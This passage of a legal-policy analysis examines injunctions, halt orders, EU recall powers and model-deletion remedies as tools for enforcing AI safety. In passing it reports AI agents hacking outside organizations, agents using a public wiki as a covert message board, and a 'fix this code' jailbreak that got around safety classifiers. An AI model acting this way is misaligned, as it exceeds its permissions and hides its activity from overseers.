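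Courts can also respond to disobedience by making the order stricter, as happened in Epic v. Apple, a dispute between the maker of the game Fortnite and the operator of the iPhone's App Store. In 2021, a federal judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways to pay.

Apple allowed the links but made them unattractive. It charged a 27 percent commission on purchases outside the app, according to iClarified's *Apple Fires Back at Epic in Supreme Court App Store Appeal* (2026). Its usual commission was up to 30 percent, so a developer that also had to pay a card processor would save little or nothing. Apple also restricted where the links could appear and added a warning screen. Perez reports that the judge found Apple had designed the screen to deter customers from continuing.

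Apple had tried to keep nearly all of its commission on those purchases. In April 2025, the judge held Apple in civil contempt and forbade it to charge any commission on them. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy.

A developer could respond to a safety order much as Apple did. If a court required an outside expert to approve dangerous tests, the company might choose an undemanding expert, define "dangerous" narrowly or divide one risky test into several that looked harmless. The judge could then appoint the expert or ban the tests until the company complied properly. A developer that expected this would have less reason to evade the order.

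Federal judges may not be able to keep responding this way. In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be held in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct at issue. Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports that Apple argues it should not be punished on that basis. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the court, also rejected the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026).

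Epic argues that Apple deliberately circumvented the order and that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (quoted in Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia and Microsoft support Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). States have an interest in the outcome because they often enforce their laws through injunctions.

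Apple has a reasonable point that, in fairness, a company should be able to tell what an order forbids. But a rule allowing everything an order failed to mention would be especially damaging in AI, because a judge cannot predict how laboratories will run tests a year later. A ruling for Apple would not automatically bind California's courts on their own contempt law, though it would probably influence them. Enforcers would then need longer, more detailed orders and have to return to court whenever a developer found a gap.

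### Can an injunction make up for a small fine?

Supporters of injunctions can argue that the low fines in SB 53 hardly matter if a court can stop a model. The arithmetic supports this in one situation, based on the earlier example of a developer that gained $48 million by releasing a model a week early. If a court then took the model off the market for 13 weeks, and each week cost the developer as much as the early week had earned, the developer would lose about $625 million. A chance of about 8 percent of such an order would make the early release unprofitable on average.

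Most orders would cost far less. If a judge only tells a company to add the monitoring it should already have had, the company pays what compliance would have cost and keeps whatever it gained before the order. A company that expected nothing worse could therefore wait to be sued before complying. To deter the first violation, a court would have to take away those gains, impose a large penalty or burden the company more than compliance would have. Making the defendant give up its profits could therefore be an important part of California's case, even if the amount is hard to prove.

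Judges are likely to prefer less burdensome orders. A monitoring requirement is easier to justify than a halt, and an appeals court is less likely to overturn it. Perez finds that courts usually order stops after harm has occurred and are least equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm he studied, no court, official or company stopped the system.

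Delay weakens even a strict order. Florida requested a temporary injunction in September, and almost ten weeks later there was still no reported ruling. Apple's dispute over the 2021 injunction has lasted more than five years. Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court* reports that the Supreme Court briefly paused the case after the trial judge had refused to.

AI companies replace their models much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. An order that named GPT-5.3-Codex might have arrived after most customers had moved to GPT-5.6. Orders about testing practices would stay relevant longer, since a developer tests every new generation.

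Someone also has to check that the company obeys the order. A judge has no special ability to tell whether a test environment is secure, and a developer may redesign it every few months. The judge could appoint an expert with access to test records and authority to report violations. The developer could pay for this, which would be expensive for a court but not for a frontier developer. Perez notes that judges in the antitrust cases against Microsoft and Google imposed conditions on how the companies did business and kept them under supervision.

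If a hospital or software company has built its work around a model, a sudden halt could harm people who had nothing to do with the violation, and the judge has to weigh that harm. Stopping an AI agent can also leave tasks it scheduled and instructions it gave earlier active in other systems. American workplace safety law allows a court-ordered shutdown of a dangerous factory to proceed in a "safe and orderly manner". A court could similarly give an AI developer's customers time to move to another model, but if the original model is dangerous, they would still be using it during that time.

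Stopping an internal test before a model's release inconveniences only the developer and a few researchers, while withdrawing a popular model could disrupt millions of people. An enforcer therefore has its best chance of winning a halt order before release, but that is also when the company holds nearly all the evidence. By the time users can describe the harm, many others may depend on the model. This is one reason some laws let officials act without first persuading a judge.

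## Halt orders from officials, without a court first

A legislature can let an official stop a product by signing an order. The official must first find that a required condition exists, such as an imminent danger, and the order then binds the company immediately. The company can ask for a hearing or go to court, but it usually has to obey in the meantime. It therefore loses sales while the dispute is pending, whereas in a lawsuit for an injunction the public stays exposed until the court acts.

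American courts have long allowed officials to act in emergencies before a court reviews the decision. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let inspectors destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Today a company can normally challenge a federal agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can cancel an order that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, and can suspend it while the case is being decided.

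In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which largely excludes court review, to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline in less than a day.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests) blocking most cybersecurity tasks. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

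On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to the Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

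Anthropic did not comply with that demand. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter required a license to export either model to any destination or release it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reports that users lost Fable by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the 90-minute warning and less than five hours after the letter.

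The terms allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew them from everyone. Officials apparently intended this. The commentator TheZvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, cites a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to that account, Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei said the company could not offer the model under these terms.

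Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after 18 days offline.

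In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

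The case shows that an official can stop a hosted model within hours. In the early-release example above, each week of a new model was worth about $48 million. At that rate, 18 days offline would cost about $123 million, or 123 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the order did not enforce SB 53 or any other AI safety law, and the government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking one.

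The speed also depended on Anthropic, which ran the models itself or through a few cloud companies, knew where they were and chose to obey. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, an order could not have recalled them. An order also would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because officials did not know about the attack until it was over.

### Was access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. It has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they usually concern specific customers and often precede a public rule. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

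The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The regulation is also an odd basis for cutting off a customer in Canada, which is not one of those countries.

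A more basic difficulty is that users never received the model. They sent it questions over the internet and got answers, while the weights stayed on servers. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not count remote access to software as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

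One plausible reply from the government is that access may gradually transfer what the model can do, because foreign laboratories can send it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because, under export rules, releasing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

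The second reply is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model gives information needed to build a cyberweapon, sending that information abroad might be an export even though the model stays in the country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable and calls the overall legal framework "facially plausible". But he wrote before the letter was public, and the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. A ban on dangerous outputs would also not have affected most uses of Fable.

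No court made these decisions. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts officials' functions under this export law from the main procedural and judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce therefore did not have to invite public comment first, and a company cannot bring the usual claim that an order was arbitrary. It can still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress authorized, but those claims are harder to win.

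Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that lasts 18 days can end before a judge rules on the difficult legal questions, and the government can then use the same legal theory again.

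Anthropic had good reason not to sue, because it was negotiating with the same officials for its models' return and a lawsuit could have prolonged the shutdown. TheZvi thought the company would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that suing might end the chance of a settlement.

### A dispute over the evidence

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

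Katie Moussouris, a security expert, gave a similar account. She said the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review it for security problems but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Her view carries more weight than Anthropic's because the company had an obvious interest in the result, although Anthropic chose to show her the report.

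David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, described the jailbreak as far more serious. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, it made a cyberweapon operable, and the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials could also argue that a harmless demonstration proves little about safety. If a request to repair practice code can get past the safeguards, so might a slightly different request to attack a bank.

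TheZvi suggested an experiment that could have settled much of this. Testers would choose real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. They would then attack it with Fable, using the disputed technique, and with the weaker models. If Fable does no better than the weaker models, the jailbreak has not released the dangerous ability. The test might take days, so it could not have come before an emergency order, but its result could have determined how long the order lasted.

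The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is capable of such work. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the models' risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said assessing models was the Center's job, not his bureau's. Anthropic says the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the department needed to stop the model, unless officials had evidence they have not published.

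Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but a letter that creates a license requirement does not need their approval, so cutting off all foreign users took fewer officials than licensing one of them might have.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

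In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after withdrawing it. By then it had added clearer privacy information, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and a step asking Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI did not have to retrain or delete its model, so the halt did little about the data already used in training.

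The Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less successful. In January 2025 the authority asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, after the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The dispute lasted longer than OpenAI's, which had ended within weeks.

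DeepSeek had published the weights of its leading model ten days before the order, so Italians could still download them and run the model on their own computers or through another company. Because this sent no data to DeepSeek, the order was enough for a privacy regulator concerned with what DeepSeek did with the data, but it would have done very little for an enforcer worried about what the model could do.

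### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also request steps to comply with the act or to reduce a risk. Although these are requests rather than orders, a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, as described earlier.

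The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious, substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger to the Union. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition, so as written, the harsher measures are easier to request. In practice, a court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding, but the article does not require this dialogue.

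The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) introduced a faster procedure in July 2026. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the available evidence points to a breach. By contrast, a company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

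The Commission wrote the regulation under clauses of the AI Act that let it set out procedures for evaluations and fines, so a company might argue that a power to block a product needs firmer support in the act itself. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation merely adds a procedure for urgent cases. Challenging a binding measure in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend it, so the company would have to ask a judge to suspend it and show why it could not wait.

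The same regulation addresses the shortage of evidence that made the June case hard to judge. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. With that access, officials would not have to rely on a report from a competitor or an investor.

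So far the European Commission has mostly asked companies for information. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with companies as the first tool, with formal powers held in reserve. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received one, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

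The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board and researchers published details of the attack on RubyGems. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model by early December.

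The investigation may expose a gap in the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, because these are all ways to remove a product from a market. OpenAI's most capable agent in the July attack was an internal prototype with no customers, so it could not be recalled from the market. Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. If the act does apply to that model, the Commission might still request better safeguards.

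The fine may also be too small to make a company withdraw a model. If a company the size of OpenAI earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, its European revenue would match the maximum fine in about 55 days. If the Commission fined it only once, a company that defied a withdrawal order for longer than that could earn more than it paid. The Commission would need to impose further fines, or rely on app stores and cloud providers to stop selling the model.

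### Bills for an emergency power in the United States

The AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, both introduced in Congress in July 2026, directly address stopping AI systems. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face attack. Congress had enacted no general power to halt AI systems by early October, according to Perez.

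The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find, in writing, an imminent catastrophic risk, with much the same thresholds as in SB 53. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing either would require a new finding. The company would get an expedited hearing where the government would have to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed.

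Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. That is about 7 percent of OpenAI's average daily revenue, so a company might still profit from running an important model despite the order. The bill also makes willful violations a crime, which should worry executives more than the fines.

This power would cover the July prototype because it extends to internal use. But the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the Secretary might have struggled to show that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were imminent. The June jailbreak looks even further from that threshold on the published evidence.

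The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June order would be harder but perhaps still possible, since an official could describe the concern as foreign espionage and use export law again.

The Secretary would also need to learn of the danger in time. The bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody. The roughly five largest developers would also have to hire outside verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government. An attack that lasted two and a half days could therefore be over before anyone had to report it. Other developers would not have to hire verifiers, and the office receiving incident reports could not subpoena documents.

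Along with creating the new power, the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the central parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. States could still use general laws, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Orders like these are rare. Perez found that nobody stopped 80 percent of incidents, the figure given earlier. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under rules he set beforehand, and kept 1,213 of them for the analysis.

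He also asked what was missing in cases where someone could have stopped the system but did not. For harms to information, the economy or society, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, meaning nobody had the authority to act. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly technical. New legal powers might therefore help a good deal with the first group but much less with runaway agents, unless developers also build systems that someone can reliably switch off.

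The 80 percent figure is a rough guide to how well stopping works. A system halted before it hurts anyone may never enter a collection of harmful incidents, so the collection probably understates successful stops. Some harms, such as a single false statement, are over before a stop could help. Using two models reduces the effect of either one's quirks, but both can make the same mistake when a news report gives few details.

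Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system could run again. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but that requirement alone does not determine who may press the button or on what evidence.

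### Speed against error and favoritism

Even Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute with fair, clear rules grounded in technical facts. The disagreement is mostly about how much an official should have to prove before blocking a release, and to whom.

An official has to compare the harm a halt would probably prevent with what the halt costs. Suppose a model could cause $10 billion in damage, and stopping it costs the developer and its customers $100 million a week. A one-week halt breaks even if it has a 1 percent chance of preventing the damage, so an official can reasonably act on weak evidence at those stakes. But if testing during that week lowers the estimated chance to 0.1 percent, halting the model for another week would cost ten times what it could be expected to save.

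This favors short orders that expire unless officials produce better evidence. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order follows that pattern, although its 45-day term is more than twice as long as Fable was offline. The June letter applied "until further notice", so the government never had to justify extending it.

Mistaken halts also affect people who did nothing wrong. For two weeks, the order stopped companies from using Mythos to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers could exploit them, even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable. According to TheZvi, officials refused Britain an exemption, which shut out a British government institute that had helped test Fable's safeguards.

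The discretion that lets officials act quickly also lets them punish a company they dislike. The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. But the executive order created only a voluntary process for sharing models before release, and it expressly did not authorize a licensing requirement.

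None of this proves that the motive was political. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would also have to go through the administration. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Still, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a halt is justified or vindictive when it comes in a secret letter to one company, without published reasons or ordinary court review.

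Requiring a written finding and applying one threshold to every developer would make favoritism easier to detect. Favoritism would still be possible, because the FRONTIER Act gives the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, who could also do nothing about a dangerous model from a friendly company. A judge can review an order, but would find it much harder to force a reluctant Secretary to issue one.

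A halt power can affect companies even when officials don't use it. Kessler told lawmakers that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. That gives developers a strong reason to show officials their models before release, which could improve safety if officials test them well. But a developer that fears an unpredictable order has more reason to stay on good terms with the administration than to keep the promises in its safety framework.

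## Orders to delete a model: legal basis and cases

When the government lifted its order against Fable 5, Anthropic still had the model and could offer it again the next day. If the order had required deletion, Anthropic would have had no model to restore. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, began ordering companies to delete algorithms they had built with wrongly obtained personal data. If the FTC had ordered them to delete only the data, they could have kept what they had learned from it.

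### The FTC's cases

Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that profiled American voters, was the first target. It worked with a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, whose app asked Facebook users to answer a survey and share their profile data. Half of the participants initially refused, so the firm and Kogan added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". The app collected their Facebook user IDs anyway, along with data about 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used the data to train an algorithm that predicted people's personalities from the pages they had liked.

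Cambridge Analytica never agreed to a settlement, although Mintz (2024), a law firm, describes the outcome as one. The company had filed for bankruptcy and did not answer the FTC's complaint, so the commissioners accepted the allegations as undisputed. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Noah Phillips relied on the agency's general power to stop deceptive practices and to word its orders broadly enough to prevent similar practices. Nobody had asked for a specific argument for destroying algorithms, and he did not give one.

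The FTC's *Final Order* also required the company to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. There was reason to doubt such assurances, because Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica had already certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, yet Phillips notes that others still had it.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company promised to apply face recognition only if users chose it, then switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company used customers' photos to improve face-recognition software that it sold to other businesses. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge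 the order in court.

Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, welcomed the requirement that Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He pointed out that earlier settlements had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data. But he regretted that Everalbum paid nothing. The FTC could not seek a fine for a first offense of this kind, so deletion had to serve as the penalty. When the FTC made the order final, it was still urging Congress to allow such fines.

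Everalbum stayed in business after the order. The company, now called Paravision, said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision told the FTC that it was selling face recognition trained on public datasets, images of consenting employees and pictures bought from suppliers, and described this technology as among the highest-ranked in the world. The company evidently did not need customers' photos to build a good product. A frontier developer might also be able to replace a deleted model, though at far greater cost.

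In 2022 the FTC combined deletion with a fine. WW International, the company behind Weight Watchers, had marketed a weight-management app called Kurbo to children as young as eight and collected their health information without their parents' permission. WW and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, the Justice Department announced. This was the first children's privacy case in which the agency required companies to destroy algorithms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

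The 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the closest to AI safety enforcement. For eight years Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or monitored its errors afterwards. It also fed the system poor-quality images, which made false matches more likely.

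The FTC's deletion clause required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed using them, and to tell other companies to do the same. If a supplier had trained its face-recognition model entirely on other pictures, the clause would apparently not have covered it, however badly the model performed in Rite Aid's stores. The FTC dealt with the danger of face recognition by banning Rite Aid from using it for surveillance for five years and setting conditions for any later use.

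| Case | Algorithms to destroy | Deadline | Payment | How the company had to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "any algorithms or equations" that came wholly or partly from the data | 10 days | None | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum, 2021 | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" Ever users' biometric information | 90 days | None | Sworn statement, then a compliance report after a year |
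| WW International, 2022 | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" children's information from Kurbo | 90 days | $1.5 million | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | "any algorithms or other products" developed using the images | 45 days for the images, according to HIPAA Journal | None announced | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

### An untested power

None of these four companies contested the deletion clause. Cambridge Analytica did not respond, and the other three settled. A judge approved the WW order, but only after both sides had agreed to it. The companies' systems were small and specialized compared with a frontier model, and no court appears to have ordered the deletion of a frontier model.

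A developer that did object to a deletion order would have a serious argument. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC invoked against Rite Aid, lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that this section does not let the agency recover money that a company gained unlawfully. A developer could argue that destroying a valuable model also takes away a past gain, as the remedy's common name, algorithmic disgorgement, suggests. The FTC could reply that each further use of the model continues the original wrong, so deletion prevents future violations.

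The FTC may not want to have that argument. Deletion was a common remedy under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when it acted against WW and Rite Aid. Later the agency settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match without requiring them to pay anything or delete any data, Law360 reports. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that all options remained open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

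In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could produce fake product reviews. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the agency concluded that its original complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Although the order did not require Rytr to delete a model, its reversal gives a company facing a 20-year order like Everalbum's some reason to hope that different commissioners will cancel it. There appear to have been no prominent new orders to delete a model in 2025 or 2026.

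### Copyright law's power to destroy

Copyright owners have an older way to seek a model's deletion. Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a judge, as part of a final judgment, order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the things used to make them, such as printing plates, molds and master tapes. The New York Times requested the destruction under this section of models and training sets that contained its articles in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

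To use section 503(b) against a model, a copyright owner could argue that the model is an infringing copy, or that it resembles a printing plate because people can use it to make copies. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend the first argument. Under American law, a copy must be fixed in a reasonably permanent form, and someone must be able to perceive the work in it, with a machine's help if necessary. The paper argues that models qualify because weights are stable files and researchers have extracted training material from them. A filter that stops a chatbot from reciting a book does not remove the book from the weights.

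But a model retains some works much more fully than others. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that useful models mostly learn general patterns but also memorize a portion of their training data almost exactly. A model might therefore contain a copy of one novel and only faint statistical traces of another. A judge who accepted the argument for the first novel would still have to decide whether it justified destroying everything the model had learned from millions of other works.

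European judges have disagreed about whether models contain copies, though the systems before them also differed. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither decision binds American courts. Even an American judge who found that a model was a copy would not have to order its destruction, because under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act a court "may" do so but is not required to.

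The largest known AI copyright settlement did not require the developer, Anthropic, to delete or retrain a model. A group of authors had sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, meaning copying that the law permits without the owner's consent, but that collecting millions of pirated books in a permanent library was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

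This outcome follows from the ruling. If the training was lawful, the models were not the product of the violation still in dispute, so the authors had little basis for demanding that the models be destroyed. The payment was nevertheless 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and about as large as the maximum European fine calculated earlier for OpenAI. A payment can evidently be a heavy sanction when a statute sets damages for each work and the case covers half a million works.

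### Deleting the data or deleting the model

Utsunomiya and colleagues think that requiring developers caught taking data without permission to delete only the data gives companies a reason to take it. A developer that does so saves the cost of a license and finishes its model sooner. By the time anyone objects, the model's weights already capture the value of the data, so the developer loses little by deleting the original files.

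Deterrence is one reason to order deletion of the model and not just the data. Suppose a license would have cost $100 million, and the only sanction for training without one is deletion of the data afterward. Even if enforcers caught every offender, each would keep the $100 million it had saved, because losing the data after training would cost it almost nothing.

Their legal premise, that training on copyrighted work without permission is itself an infringement, is weaker than their economic argument. Alsup rejected that premise for the plaintiffs' books in the same ruling they cite for its treatment of pirated libraries. They answer that a developer may still have broken a license or a website's terms of use, or profited unfairly from someone else's investment in collecting the data. These claims could survive a fair-use defense, but a judge could often compensate the owner with money and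 would need a further reason to order the model deleted.

The argument against deletion is that it wastes something valuable and punishes bystanders. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Model Disgorgement* that retraining a model from scratch whenever someone objects to part of its data is not viable for systems with hundreds of billions of parameters. The replacement would also behave differently, which can break software built around the original. These researchers worked for Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to AI models, so their employer had an interest in milder remedies. But the harm to customers is real. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* how one company may adapt a model that another trained, so a customer can lose its own work because of a violation it knew nothing about.

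The share of the training data in dispute also matters. Bogen and colleagues think it would probably be "extreme" to erase a whole model because one person has used a European right to have their data deleted, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data. The order against Everalbum, by contrast, applied to any model developed even "in part" with the disputed photos. That wording is tolerable for a face recognizer trained largely on customers' pictures, but applied literally to a frontier model, it could require a developer to destroy a system worth billions because of a tiny fraction of its training data.

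A developer can prepare for partial deletion. Achille and colleagues describe dividing the data among many smaller models that work together, so that the developer can remove or retrain only those trained on the disputed data. In results they cite, removing an item took as little as 0.3 percent of the resources needed for full retraining, but the combined system made more mistakes. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest saving the weights frequently during training. If a source later proved unlawful, the developer could resume from the last version saved before that data was used, though this would save little if the data was used from the start.

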